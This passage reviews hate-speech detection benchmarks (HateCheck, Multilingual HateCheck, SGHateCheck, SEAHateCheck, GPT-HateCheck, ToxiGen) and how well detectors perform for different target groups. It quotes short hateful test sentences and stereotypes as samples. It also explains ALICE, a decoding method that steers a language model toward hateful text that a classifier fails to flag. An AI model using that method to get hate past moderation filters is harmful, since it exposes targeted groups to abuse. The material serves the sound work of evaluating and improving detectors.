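Detection improved for unseen groups here but transferred poorly in the ten-group experiment because the sentences were different. A detector that has learned to flag "[Group] are disgusting" for six groups needs to learn only a new name to flag it for the seventh. In the ten-group experiment, the hateful texts about each group had their own vocabulary and stereotypes. Examples about other groups may therefore be enough for detecting open insults that could target anyone, but much less useful for detecting hate that depends on knowledge about one group.

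The decline on ordinary tweets came partly from patterns that hold only in HateCheck. Text with spaces between the letters of a word is always hateful in HateCheck, because the test set uses misspellings only to disguise hate. After the extra training, the probability that one detector gave to the correct label, non-hateful, fell from 98% to 1% for a tweet that spaced out the letters of a request for a scholarship. Threatening language is also always hateful in HateCheck, and the prediction for a harmless joke about shooting changed in a similar way.

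A later study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), found that mixing ordinary examples into the later stage of training reduces such side effects somewhat. It still advises against training on tests of this kind "in the current technological state". HateCheck's cases have been public since the test appeared, so the large amounts of web text used to train a language model may include them. The model's score could then overstate how well it handles new sentences.

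### Scores of newer systems

Commercial systems now do far better on HateCheck overall. Willats, Pennington and colleagues tested several in April and May 2025 for *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). They work for Contextual AI, which makes one of the systems tested, but the figures below are for other companies' products and use only each system's hate-specific categories.

| System | Hateful cases caught | Harmless cases passed |
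|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 100% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model | 81% | 97% |
| Perspective | 81% | 79% |

In December 2020, with the same type of score and the same threshold, Perspective caught 89.5% of hateful cases and passed 48.2% of harmless ones. In the later test, it flagged far fewer harmless sentences but missed somewhat more hate. Willats and colleagues do not break these results down by group, so the 19% of hateful cases that Llama Guard missed could be spread evenly or mostly involve two or three groups.

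For GPT-3.5, Das and colleagues report the highest macro F1 for women (91.4) and the lowest for Black people (83.9). This ranking is weak evidence of unequal protection, because the model caught nearly all hateful cases in English and made most of its errors on harmless ones, which differ between groups. For example, 19 of the harmless cases about Black people contain a reclaimed slur, while none of those about trans people do.

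The comparison in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* avoids this problem by using only the 421 matched sentences. It covers four 2026 language models from Chinese companies and measures how often each misses hate against a group beyond what the sentences themselves would explain:

excess miss rate for women = share of hateful sentences missed when they name women − average share missed when the same sentences name the other six groups

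All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on hateful and harmless cases) of at least 95%. But the excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.6 for MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure could be chance. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. No other group had a significant excess in any model. The gap for women is much smaller than in the 2020 detector, since even Hy4 missed only about one in ten hateful sentences about them. Still, women come last in systems with very different training.

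The models also had to explain their answers. When Hy4 missed a sentence about women, it often described the hostility as personal. For example, it called "I really can't stand women like you" a dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women and got right for at least one other group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers treat these explanations as the criteria the model stated, not as the causes of its answers.

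Some of the gap may come from templates that suit women less well than other groups. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic. A reader could reasonably think that a threat to "that woman" has nothing to do with her sex, in which case it would not be hate speech under HateCheck's definition. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which clearly targets women as a group.

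The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 new misses, the model's stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. The definition names national origin, under which Röttger and colleagues had placed immigrants, but not immigration status. A similar choice of words could leave a group unprotected on a platform that relies on a language model to apply its rules.

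### What the test leaves out

HateCheck can reveal a detector's weaknesses but can't certify that it works. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the test alongside real posts. In 2025, OpenAI's service caught every hateful case in HateCheck, but Hartmann and colleagues found that same year that it missed implicit hate. Only one of HateCheck's 18 hateful tests covers implicit hate.

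The cases are also simple. They average nine words, and the lead researcher wrote most of them, so the phrasing varies little. They contain no images, conversations or new slang. Two thirds are hateful, far more than on a real platform, so accuracy on HateCheck does not predict what share of a detector's flags would be correct there.

HateCheck omits most targeted groups, including Jewish, Asian and older people. It also has no sentences about people attacked for two characteristics at once, although one interviewee, a Black woman, described receiving abuse that was both racist and sexist. Equal scores for the seven groups do not guarantee similar scores for other groups. When Willats and colleagues put homeless people, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and Trump voters into the templates, Perspective's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.14, though many definitions of hate speech do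 not cover attacks on these groups. Other researchers have since written versions of the test for more groups and languages.

Templates also limit the kinds of hate the test can contain. Each sentence has to make sense for women, Muslims and disabled people alike, which favours general expressions of disgust, hatred or violence. An insinuation about transgender people and bathrooms would be meaningless with "immigrants" in the slot. A detector could therefore get identical HateCheck scores for two groups and still miss most of the hate that is specific to one of them.

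## Functional tests for more languages and more groups

Translating HateCheck's English sentences is not enough to test detectors in other languages, because hate speech in those languages targets other groups and the grammar may not allow one group's name to replace another.

### Ten languages with seven groups each

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, one native speaker with experience of hate-speech research or labelling wrote the cases, adapting the English sentences freely. The ten suites contain 36,582 cases in total. The researchers dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, such as Arabic typed in Latin letters.

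The researchers selected seven groups for each language to suit its culture. Women, trans people and gay people appear in all ten suites. Jews appear in the German and Polish suites, among others, and indigenous people in the Spanish and Portuguese ones. The Hindi suite includes lower castes and people from North-East India, but not disabled people.

The templates also had to follow each language's grammar. In German, for example, "the Jew" is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence but "den Juden" as its object. The researchers therefore marked each slot for gender, number and case, and filled it with the matching form of the group's name.

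Three native speakers checked every case. At least two of the three disagreed with the writer's label on 0.7% of cases in Italian and 21.2% in French. The language experts blamed most of the disagreement on annotators who had not followed the guidelines, for instance by labelling abuse of unprotected groups as hate. The researchers kept all the cases, although they had removed disputed ones from the English original, so the French labels are less certain.

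### Scores by group and the failure on slurs

Röttger and colleagues tested a detector that they had built on XLM-T, a multilingual language model, and trained on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The French, Italian and Mandarin suites cover almost the same seven groups, so their results can be compared. The table gives macro F1 on sentences that differ only in the group named.

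| Group, from lowest to highest score in French | French | Mandarin | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 56.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Black people | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Immigrants (refugees in French, foreigners in Mandarin) | 66.8 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Women | 70.9 | 74.5 | 70.1 |

The gap between groups is 14.5 points in French and about 8 in Italian and Mandarin. The lowest-scoring group also differs by language: gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. A developer who checked one language could not assume that the same group would score lowest in another.

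The scores partly match the coverage of the training data. The Spanish tweets came from a competition on hate against immigrants and women, and the definition used for the Italian tweets names immigrants, Muslims and Roma. In both French and Italian, the three highest-scoring groups are women, immigrants and Muslims. In Mandarin, women and immigrants also score highest, but Muslims come second to last. The match is only suggestive, because all three columns are results for the same detector, and nobody retrained it on tweets about other groups. Macro F1 also combines missed hate with harmless text wrongly flagged as hate, so the scores don't separate the two errors.

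The detector did worst on hateful sentences that relied on a slur. It caught 43.3% of them in Spanish, 51.1% in Polish and 52.1% in Italian, but between 84% and 95% of openly dehumanising sentences in the same languages. Spanish and Italian were training languages, so having labelled examples in a language was not enough to prevent this. A slur often replaces the group's name, and the sentence may contain nothing else hostile for a detector that has not learned the word to pick up. Having few training examples about a group is probably especially harmful for detecting slurs, since examples about other groups do not teach the detector that group's slurs.

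When Das and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the ten suites in 2023, it caught most of the hate but flagged many harmless sentences. In Hindi, its F1 was 96.3 for hateful cases and 38.3 for harmless ones. It correctly labelled as harmless only 4.1% of the Hindi sentences that criticise hate by referring to it, compared with 59.6% in English. People answering hate in Hindi would have been far more likely to have their replies flagged than people doing so in English.

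### Castes, older people and people with HIV

*HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) is a larger Hindi suite that covers ten groups. These include Dalits, lower castes, Bangladeshis and Pakistanis, as well as Hindus, India's religious majority. Six of its tests reflect how people mix Hindi and English online, for example by typing Hindi in Latin letters or switching language mid-sentence.

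Perspective caught 69.7% of the hateful cases in standard Hindi but only 30.4% of the mixed ones. One detector based on multilingual BERT fell from 69.1% to 14.0%, and another from 53.5% to 45.0%. A suite written only in standard Hindi would have missed this weakness, which could let hate against any of the ten groups go undetected.

In *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) covered 14 groups in four languages of Singapore: Singlish (the local form of English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. They tested five detectors they had trained on English, Mandarin and Malay data. Average F1 was lowest for older people, at 0.389, and highest for Muslims, at 0.532. These averages include two detectors that missed most hate. The gap was wider for the best detector, which was built on the language model Mistral.

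| Group | F1 of the Mistral detector |
|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.720 |
| Chinese people | 0.699 |
| Women | 0.648 |
| Malays | 0.639 |
| Mentally ill people | 0.578 |
| Buddhists | 0.544 |
| Physically disabled people | 0.534 |
| Older people | 0.462 |

Coverage is again a plausible explanation. One training set was HateXplain, in which Muslims are a frequent target, fewer than 100 posts target Buddhists, and age is not among the main targets. But Ng and colleagues had annotators check only about half of the generated cases, so the test sentences may differ somewhat between groups.

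The differences between languages were even larger. On average, the five detectors caught 63.6% of the hateful cases in Mandarin and 5.8% in Tamil, for which they had no training data. They would therefore have done little to protect Tamil speakers of any group.

Ng and colleagues also concluded that detectors handle harmless mentions of groups worse in local language than in the original HateCheck. Their evidence includes an F1 of 0.486 for positive statements in Singlish, against 0.799 in HateCheck. However, the same detectors labelled about 95% of those Singlish statements correctly. The test contains no hateful sentences, and the scores match a calculation that averages in a zero for the hateful label if a detector makes even one mistake. This gives a detector that is 99% accurate a score just under 0.5 and a perfect one a score of 1. The low F1 is therefore poor evidence that local wording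 caused more over-flagging.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Two local experts per country helped the researchers choose the groups and consulted national laws to do so. The suite includes people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand. The published list has no disability category for Indonesia. The researchers acknowledge that laws can lag behind the groups that now need protection. If a law omits a group, a suite based on that law cannot show whether detectors fail to protect that group.

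The suite has one set of cases made from templates and another written by a language model. On the second set, models without further training had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.78 for religion and ethnicity, but 0.55 for disability and 0.52 for people with HIV. Training on hate-speech datasets from the region raised the scores to 0.68 for disability and 0.65 for people with HIV, while those for religion and ethnicity mostly rose above 0.80. Scores for religion and ethnicity were also the highest on the template cases. Even the strongest models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, had lower scores for age and HIV in some languages.

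Ng and colleagues attribute the low scores to a shortage of examples about these groups, but they did not test this by changing the number of examples. Language could also explain part of the difference, because all the cases about HIV are in Tagalog or Vietnamese, while those about religion are in all four languages.

### Test cases written by a language model

Ng, Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed templates in their suite could not represent some of the ways people demean transgender people. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to solve the problem by having GPT-3.5 write the cases. They kept HateCheck's seven groups and 24 of its functional tests, leaving out those on misspellings. For each combination of group and test, they gave GPT-3.5 a description of the kind of message to write, sometimes with an example from HateCheck.

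The researchers then used a second language model, which had been trained to detect whether one text implies another, to check whether each message was hateful, concerned the right group and suited the test. For harmless sentences that negated hate, a program first removed the negation, and the model then classified the remaining text as hateful or not. These checks removed 1,143 of the 5,874 messages.

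People reviewed only the messages about trans people and those about no protected group. Of the messages that passed the automatic checks, 92.7% had the intended label, compared with 91.5% before the checks. An expert judged that 88.6% suited their functional test, but crowdworkers barely agreed on which messages did, with a kappa of 0.05. For a test of non-hateful abuse against an unprotected group, GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence calling for the eradication of heterosexuals, although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation.

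The new cases repeated fewer phrases than HateCheck's. They also had lower perplexity, meaning they were easier for another language model, GPT-2, to predict. Jin and colleagues take the lower perplexity as a sign of natural writing, but text written by one language model may be easy for a related model to predict even if it doesn't resemble real posts.

The researchers compared the two sets using HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. Its accuracy was lower on the new cases in ten of the 13 hateful tests, higher in one and within three points in two. It dropped by around 30 points in three tests, including hate phrased as a question. Wrong labels alone probably can't explain drops that large, unless they were concentrated in those tests.

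Many of the sentences that HateBERT missed used a stereotype about one group and no slur or profanity. The stereotypes were, for example, that women should look for husbands instead of careers, that Black people depend on welfare, and that gay relationships are unnatural. HateBERT had caught over 90% of the template sentences in most of the tests for strong dislike, insulting descriptions and dehumanisation, so its weakness on stereotypes was not visible in those scores.

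But HateBERT's average score fell for harmless cases as well as hateful ones, from 0.633 to 0.356 for harmless cases and from 0.911 to 0.765 for hateful ones. It did better on the new cases in seven of the 11 harmless tests. GPT-3.5's style seems to have made HateBERT less likely to flag anything, in addition to any difficulty it had with stereotypes.

The labels on SEAHateCheck's model-written cases are less certain than those on its template cases. The researchers chose SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, partly because it refused fewer requests for hateful text. They used it to generate 19,802 new cases, with already checked template cases as examples, but had people check only 400 of the new ones. Annotators' ratings of whether cases had the intended label averaged 0.80 out of 1 in Tagalog and 0.91 in Vietnamese. Their ratings of whether the Indonesian cases suited the functional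 test averaged only 0.47, which is hard to reconcile with the report that 72% of the Indonesian cases met every quality criterion, including that one.

These errors affect how to read the detectors' results. In Tagalog, o3 scored an F1 of 82.6 on template cases and 74.8 on model-written ones. The model-written cases may contain harder language, but even an excellent detector would lose points if a substantial share of their labels were wrong.

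### Fair comparison or realistic wording

| Suite | Languages | Groups | Who wrote the cases | How people checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual HateCheck | Ten | Seven per language | One native speaker per language | Three annotators per case, with disputed cases kept |
| HateCheckHIn | Hindi, including mixtures with English | Ten | The researchers | Two doctoral students, who discussed disagreements |
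| SGHateCheck | Singlish, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil | 14 | Translators, mostly revising machine translations; existing cases for Mandarin | Two or three annotators for about half the cases |
| SEAHateCheck, templates | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | Three to six categories per country | Translators, with help from language models | Three annotators for 16,415 cases, keeping only those with unanimous labels |
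| SEAHateCheck, model-written | The same four | The same categories | SEA-LION | Three annotators for 400 of 19,802 cases |
| GPT-HateCheck | English | Seven | GPT-3.5 | Three annotators for 951 of 5,874 messages, after or before automatic filtering |

Using the same templates for every group gives the fairest comparison between groups, but only within one language. Röttger and colleagues warn that their test sentences are not literal translations across languages, so a gap between French and Mandarin scores may come from differences in wording.

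Group-specific cases are closer to what people write, but they can be harder for some groups than for others. For example, a detector might catch 90% of template sentences about each of two groups, women and trans people, but 80% of the sentences written specifically about women and 55% of those written specifically about trans people. It may be worse at recognizing hostility to trans people, or the sentences about them may be subtler. Asking people to rate how openly hostile each sentence is would help distinguish these explanations, although their ratings may also depend on the target group.

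When a language model writes the test cases, it can introduce differences between groups. Jin and colleagues refined their instructions to the model using only Black people as the target. The automatic checks later kept 91% of the messages about Black people but 74% of those about women. If safety training makes a model write milder hate about some groups than others, a detector could appear to perform worse on those groups because their test sentences are milder.

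Templates can therefore show whether a detector treats a group's name differently, while group-specific cases can reveal stereotypes it has not learned to recognize. Unequal difficulty matters less when a developer is measuring the effect of new training data. If recall on the same group-specific sentences rises from 55% to 75% after a developer adds examples about trans people, the change must come from the retraining, because the sentences are no easier than before.

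## ToxiGen: machine-generated implicit hate about thirteen groups

Two years before GPT-HateCheck, Hartvigsen and colleagues used an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to write ToxiGen, a far larger collection of 274,186 short English statements about 13 minority groups. Each group has about 10,000 hateful and 10,000 harmless statements. The group with the most hateful statements has only 5% more than the group with the fewest, whereas in HateXplain it has 894 times as many. But ToxiGen's balance depends on its labels. People checked only a small part of them, and disagreed with many of those they checked.

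### What scraped data lacked

Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted to supply examples of implicit hate and harmless mentions of minorities, which scraped datasets mostly lack. With a language model, researchers can choose the group and the intended label in advance and generate as much text of each kind as they want.

Hartvigsen and colleagues calculate that 98.2% of ToxiGen's statements are implicit, compared with 30.2% of the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and 26.1% of those collected by Founta and colleagues. Their program counts a text as implicit if it contains no word from a list of profanities, so the figure describes vocabulary more than subtlety. By the same method, 92.2% of a collection of posts from the white-supremacist site Stormfront is implicit, although most of those posts were not labelled hateful.

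Some of ToxiGen's statements are quite direct. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025) quotes one, "[Group] can't be trusted to do anything important", which is openly insulting but contains no swearword. A good score on ToxiGen shows that a detector can recognise hostility expressed without offensive words, which is easier than understanding an insinuation or a coded phrase.

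### How GPT-3 wrote the statements

The researchers gathered harmless example sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 a few examples at a time, and it generated another sentence of the same kind. They added the best outputs to the examples and repeated this until each group had a few dozen. Thousands of statements about a group therefore come from a few dozen sentences and probably vary less than the same number of posts by different people.

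For 260,012 statements, GPT-3 chose each word in the ordinary way, by sampling from the words it considered most likely. For the other 14,174, the researchers used a method they call ALICE, which also takes account of a hate-speech classifier's opinion. It scores each possible next word as follows:

score = λ_L × log p_LM(next word | text so far) + λ_C × log p_CLF(text so far + next word)

Here p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the next word, and p_CLF is the probability that the classifier assigns to a chosen label once that word is added. Their weights, λ_L and λ_C, were both 0.5. The classifier was HateBERT, trained to recognise offensive language. The chosen label was the opposite of the examples' label, "harmless" after hateful examples and "hateful" after harmless ones, so ALICE searched for hateful sentences that HateBERT would miss and harmless sentences that it would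 flag.

Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 20% and another 5%. HateBERT gives the text a 10% probability of being harmless with the first word and 60% with the second. Using natural logarithms, the first word scores 0.5 × log 0.20 + 0.5 × log 0.10 = −1.96 and the second scores −1.75. ALICE therefore ranks the second word higher, although GPT-3 gives it only a quarter of the first word's probability. ALICE repeats this scoring at each step and keeps the ten highest-scoring partial sentences.

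HateBERT may give a high probability of "harmless" either because the new wording hides the hostility or because the sentence is no longer hostile. The formula rewards both equally, so ALICE can turn a hateful sentence into a harmless one that is still labeled hateful.

In a later check, HateBERT missed 59% of the hateful ALICE statements, compared with 27% of the ordinary hateful ones. Much of the extra difficulty of ALICE text was specific to HateBERT. On the human-checked test statements, HateBERT's AUC fell from 0.72 for ordinary text to 0.44, worse than guessing, for ALICE text. The AUC of a RoBERTa-based detector, which ALICE had not targeted, fell only from 0.65 to 0.59.

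Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to spread hate that filters miss. They argue that ignoring the possibility would not remove it, and that publishing the method lets other researchers improve the filters.

### How often the labels are right

ToxiGen labels each statement by its prompt, so a statement GPT-3 generated from hateful examples is labeled hateful. The researchers checked 792 statements, counting those with a harm rating above 3 out of 5 as hateful and those rated 3 as ambiguous. Only 30.2% were hateful by this rule and 4% were ambiguous, although half of the full collection is labeled hateful.

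The paper's summary reports that human annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. This figure covers only statements that the raters had already found toxic, so it does not measure how accurate the dataset's labels are. The writing was convincing, since most raters thought a person had written 90.5% of the statements.

Two other checks compared the ratings with the labels directly. The smaller one used statements that GPT-3 generated from 125 prompts, with one ordinary statement and one ALICE statement per prompt. The larger one used a random sample of the training data.

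| Check | Method | Hateful label confirmed | Harmless label confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 statements, same prompts for both methods | Ordinary | 67.7% | 95.2% |
| 250 statements, same prompts for both methods | ALICE | 40.3% | 92.1% |
| 8,960 statements, different prompts | Ordinary | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| 8,960 statements, different prompts | ALICE | 66.9% | 93.2% |

The two checks differ on which method gives more reliable hateful labels. The 40.3% comes from 62 statements and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 66.9%. The smaller check is better for comparing the methods because both started from the same prompts, but the larger one better indicates how accurate the collection's labels are.

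About 95% of ToxiGen is ordinary text, so the confirmation rates for that text matter most. At those rates, raters would judge about 5,800 of 10,000 statements labelled hateful to be hateful, and up to 1,000 of 10,000 statements labelled harmless not to be harmless. Scored against the prompt labels, a detector that agreed perfectly with the raters would appear to miss 42% of the hate, flag 10% of the harmless text and have an accuracy of 74%. A low score against these labels is therefore weak evidence that a detector is bad.

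Label errors can also create false gaps in detector performance between groups. If 80% of the hateful labels were right for one group and 50% for another, a perfect detector would seem 30 points better at recognising hate against the first group. Hartvigsen and colleagues do not report label accuracy for each group, so nobody can correct for this from the published figures.

The raters also made mistakes, such as judging a statement thanking "MGTOW" to be harmless, probably because they did not recognise the name of a misogynistic movement. Of those who worked on the project, 57% identified as white and 6% as LGBTQ+, so people outside the targeted group produced many of the ratings. Suvarna and colleagues found that members of a group and outsiders often disagree about which ToxiGen statements are harmful to that group.

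### Whether the statements are about the intended group

The human check of the 792 statements also asked whether each one mentioned the group in its prompt.

| Group | Hateful label | Harmless label | Ordinary statements that mention it | ALICE statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 10,306 | 10,554 | 83% | 87% |
| Asian people | 10,813 | 10,422 | 71% | 62% |
| Native Americans | 10,371 | 10,251 | 73% | 96% |
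| Latino people | 10,295 | 10,091 | 72% | 100% |
| Jewish people | 10,563 | 10,367 | 67% | 60% |
| Muslims | 10,579 | 10,463 | 89% | 96% |
| Chinese people | 10,489 | 10,518 | 86% | 73% |
| Mexican people | 10,511 | 10,733 | 91% | 84% |
| Middle Eastern people | 10,607 | 10,704 | 77% | 81% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 10,695 | 11,596 | 97% | 91% |
| Women | 10,535 | 11,094 | 90% | 97% |
| People with mental disabilities | 10,372 | 10,293 | 78% | 84% |
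| People with physical disabilities | 10,645 | 10,319 | 78% | 86% |

The percentages for individual groups are rough because there are, on average, about 60 statements per group across both methods. In the larger sample of 8,960, 30% of the ordinary statements had no rater who saw a reference to the exact group in the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 confuses groups or mentions several at once. Equal numbers of labels therefore do not give equal coverage, and Jewish people may have considerably fewer relevant examples than LGBTQ+ people.

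A detector trained on ToxiGen could also learn to use a statement's length as a clue to whether it is hateful. Hateful statements about women average 81 characters and harmless ones 64, whereas for Asian people the hateful ones are shorter, at 77 characters against 93. Dixon and colleagues had avoided this problem by matching lengths. ToxiGen's hateful and harmless statements also aren't paired, unlike many of HateCheck's cases, so they can differ in topic and style as well as in hostility.

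### Attempts to clean the data

In *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) revised ToxiGen by keeping only the 6,541 of roughly 10,000 human-rated statements for which all raters agreed on the target group. This removes statements about the wrong group or no clear group, but raters could still disagree about whether a remaining statement was hateful. Anyone using this version should rely on its human ratings and treat close cases with caution.

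Their own experiment gives results for all 13 groups. It compares the likelihoods that 24 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, assign to hateful and harmless statements, and does not measure how well models detect hate. The "safety score" runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model assigns every hateful statement a lower likelihood than every harmless one. Scores were below 0.5 for every group, and highest for statements about Asian, Black, Chinese and Jewish people.

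Those low scores are partly a product of the formula. Hosseini and colleagues divide each statement's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is, by its harm rating before comparing it with another statement. This cuts the perplexity of a hateful statement rated 5 to a fifth, making it seem more likely, while a harmless one rated 1 keeps its original perplexity. In the unadjusted averages, hateful statements were slightly less likely than harmless ones for every family of models. Differences between groups may also reflect how harshly people rated the statements about them.

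In *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT*, Schneider, Ghantous and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter filter to the human-rated training statements, removing those with a harm rating below 4 and those on which raters disagreed. Only 1,608 statements remained. They used these to test whether a program could name the target of a hateful text, a task for which clear examples are useful. The same filter could harm a test of implicit hate, because it would probably remove the subtlest statements along with the mislabelled ones.

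As another remedy, Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on the 8,960 human-rated statements, ran it over the whole collection and released its predictions as alternative labels. These labels should correct some errors, but they also reproduce the detector's own systematic errors. If the detector misses a stereotype about disabled people, it will label every statement that uses that stereotype as harmless, and a new detector trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

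In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau again called the prompt labels "particularly noisy". They combined ToxiGen with four collections of human-written text and had six trained students label 11,498 examples from the mixture. Even with training, the students agreed only moderately on whether a text was toxic, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56.

### What detectors learned from ToxiGen in 2022

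Despite the noise, training on ToxiGen improved older detectors. Hartvigsen and colleagues further trained HateBERT and a RoBERTa detector on equal numbers of ordinary and ALICE statements, at most about 28,000 in all. They tested both on three human-written collections and on the human-checked part of ToxiGen. The table gives their AUC scores.

| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
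|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ToxiGen, human-checked | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains on human-written text show that some of what the detectors learned from ToxiGen applies to other data. But HateBERT's score of 0.66 on DynaHate is still poor, and far below its 0.96 on ToxiGen. The researchers excluded test statements that closely resembled training statements, but GPT-3 wrote both sets from the same kind of prompts, so part of the 0.96 probably comes from learning how GPT-3 continues hateful or harmless examples.

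For both detectors, combining ordinary and ALICE text usually worked better than using either alone. The combined set was twice as large, so the improvement may be due to its size as much as to the mixture. The experiment also doesn't show whether the even coverage helped, because Hartvigsen and colleagues report no scores by group and did not train a comparison detector on a ToxiGen sample with uneven coverage.

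### Detection scores by group

Gajewska and colleagues later provided some of the missing results. They asked two language models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify the hate speech among about 200 human-rated ToxiGen statements for each of six groups. Roughly half of the statements were hateful. In some tests they gave the model a persona, a detailed description of an invented member of the target group, with background drawn from Wikipedia. They published GPT-4.1-mini's results only for tests with personas.

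| Target group | Gemini, no persona: hate missed | Gemini, no persona: harmless text flagged | Gemini, persona: hate missed | GPT-4.1-mini, persona: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 33.3% | 8.3% | 26.7% | 56.5% |
| Women | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 41.8% |
| Muslims | 47.8% | 5.1% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Jewish people | 49.5% | 17.4% | 51.6% | 78.9% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 59.6% | 2.8% | 37.2% | 48.4% |
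| Mexican people | 62.1% | 3.1% | 46.9% | 67.0% |

Without a persona, Gemini missed almost twice as much hate against Mexican people as against Black people. The published rates imply about 90 to 110 hateful statements per group, so each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 29-point difference between these two groups. The figures for women, Muslims and Jewish people are too close to rank.

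For Jewish people, Gemini has both a high miss rate and by far the most over-flagging. The errors Gajewska and colleagues describe include a harmless statement in which someone lists the antisemitic names they have been called. This statement is hard to classify for the same reason as HateCheck's counter-speech cases.

The ranking of the groups changes with the model and the instructions. With personas, Gemini missed the most hate against Muslims, while GPT-4.1-mini missed the most against Jewish people. Mexican people were among the three worst-served groups in all three sets of results, but no group was last in all of them. Personas did not reliably help. When Gajewska and colleagues used a one-line persona from the target group instead of a detailed one, Gemini missed more hate against every group than it did with no persona.

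The results without a persona only partly fit the coverage explanation. Black people are a frequent target in hate-speech datasets, and Gemini detected hate against them best. But Muslims, Jewish people and women are frequent targets too, and Gemini missed nearly half of the hateful statements about them. Gemini's training data also included far more than these datasets. ToxiGen's statements differ from group to group, so those about Mexican people may simply be subtler.

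HateCheck's matched sentences avoid that last problem, and they produced a different ranking of the groups. Women came last for all four 2026 models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, while Gemini missed less ToxiGen hate against women than against most other groups. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a model can recognise the stereotypes about women that GPT-3 produced and still misread a plain expression of dislike as a personal matter, or the reverse.

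*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ranks the groups differently again. It averages AUC over eight language models on data that include white people and Christians, who are not among ToxiGen's groups. Detection was best for LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and Christians (0.67), and worst for women (0.57) and Black people (0.58). On ToxiGen, Gemini performed best for Black people, and LGBTQ+ people were one of the two groups for which it performed worst. A ranking from one test set is therefore a poor basis for deciding which group needs more training data everywhere.

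The mixed test set of Atil and colleagues adds results for more groups but is too small to rank them reliably. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% across its target categories. Only nine of the 982 test texts concern Mexican people and 16 concern Native Americans, so one more mistake about Mexican people would lower accuracy for that group by 11 points. Atil and colleagues found that accuracy did not follow the number of examples about each group. For BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained on the same collection, this is mild evidence that accuracy does not simply depend on coverage. They only prompted the other language models, so the number of training examples in the collection could not explain those models' results.

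About 40% of the test set comes from ToxiGen, and accuracy was 20% higher on that part than on the human-written text. The comparison isn't exact, because the human-written posts come from other collections with other topics. Still, by 2025 the statements generated with GPT-3 to challenge detectors appeared to be easier to classify than the human-written posts.

### What ToxiGen leaves out

Hartvigsen and colleagues chose groups that are minorities from an American point of view. The collection omits Dalits, Roma people and older people, as well as dominant groups such as men and white people. It includes trans people only within the LGBTQ+ category and has no separate category for immigrants, one of HateCheck's seven groups. Hartvigsen and colleagues leave combinations of groups to future work, and Hosseini and colleagues mention one such combination, Middle Eastern women, as a gap.

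The 13 categories overlap. Chinese people are also Asian, most Mexican people in the United States are also Latino, and many Middle Eastern people are Muslim. ToxiGen has about 10,000 hateful statements in each of the Asian and Chinese categories. If Chinese people are counted as part of the Asian group, the total is over 21,000, twice as many as for Black people. The overlap also affects scoring, because a program that identifies the target of a statement labelled "Chinese" as "Asian" isn't clearly wrong.

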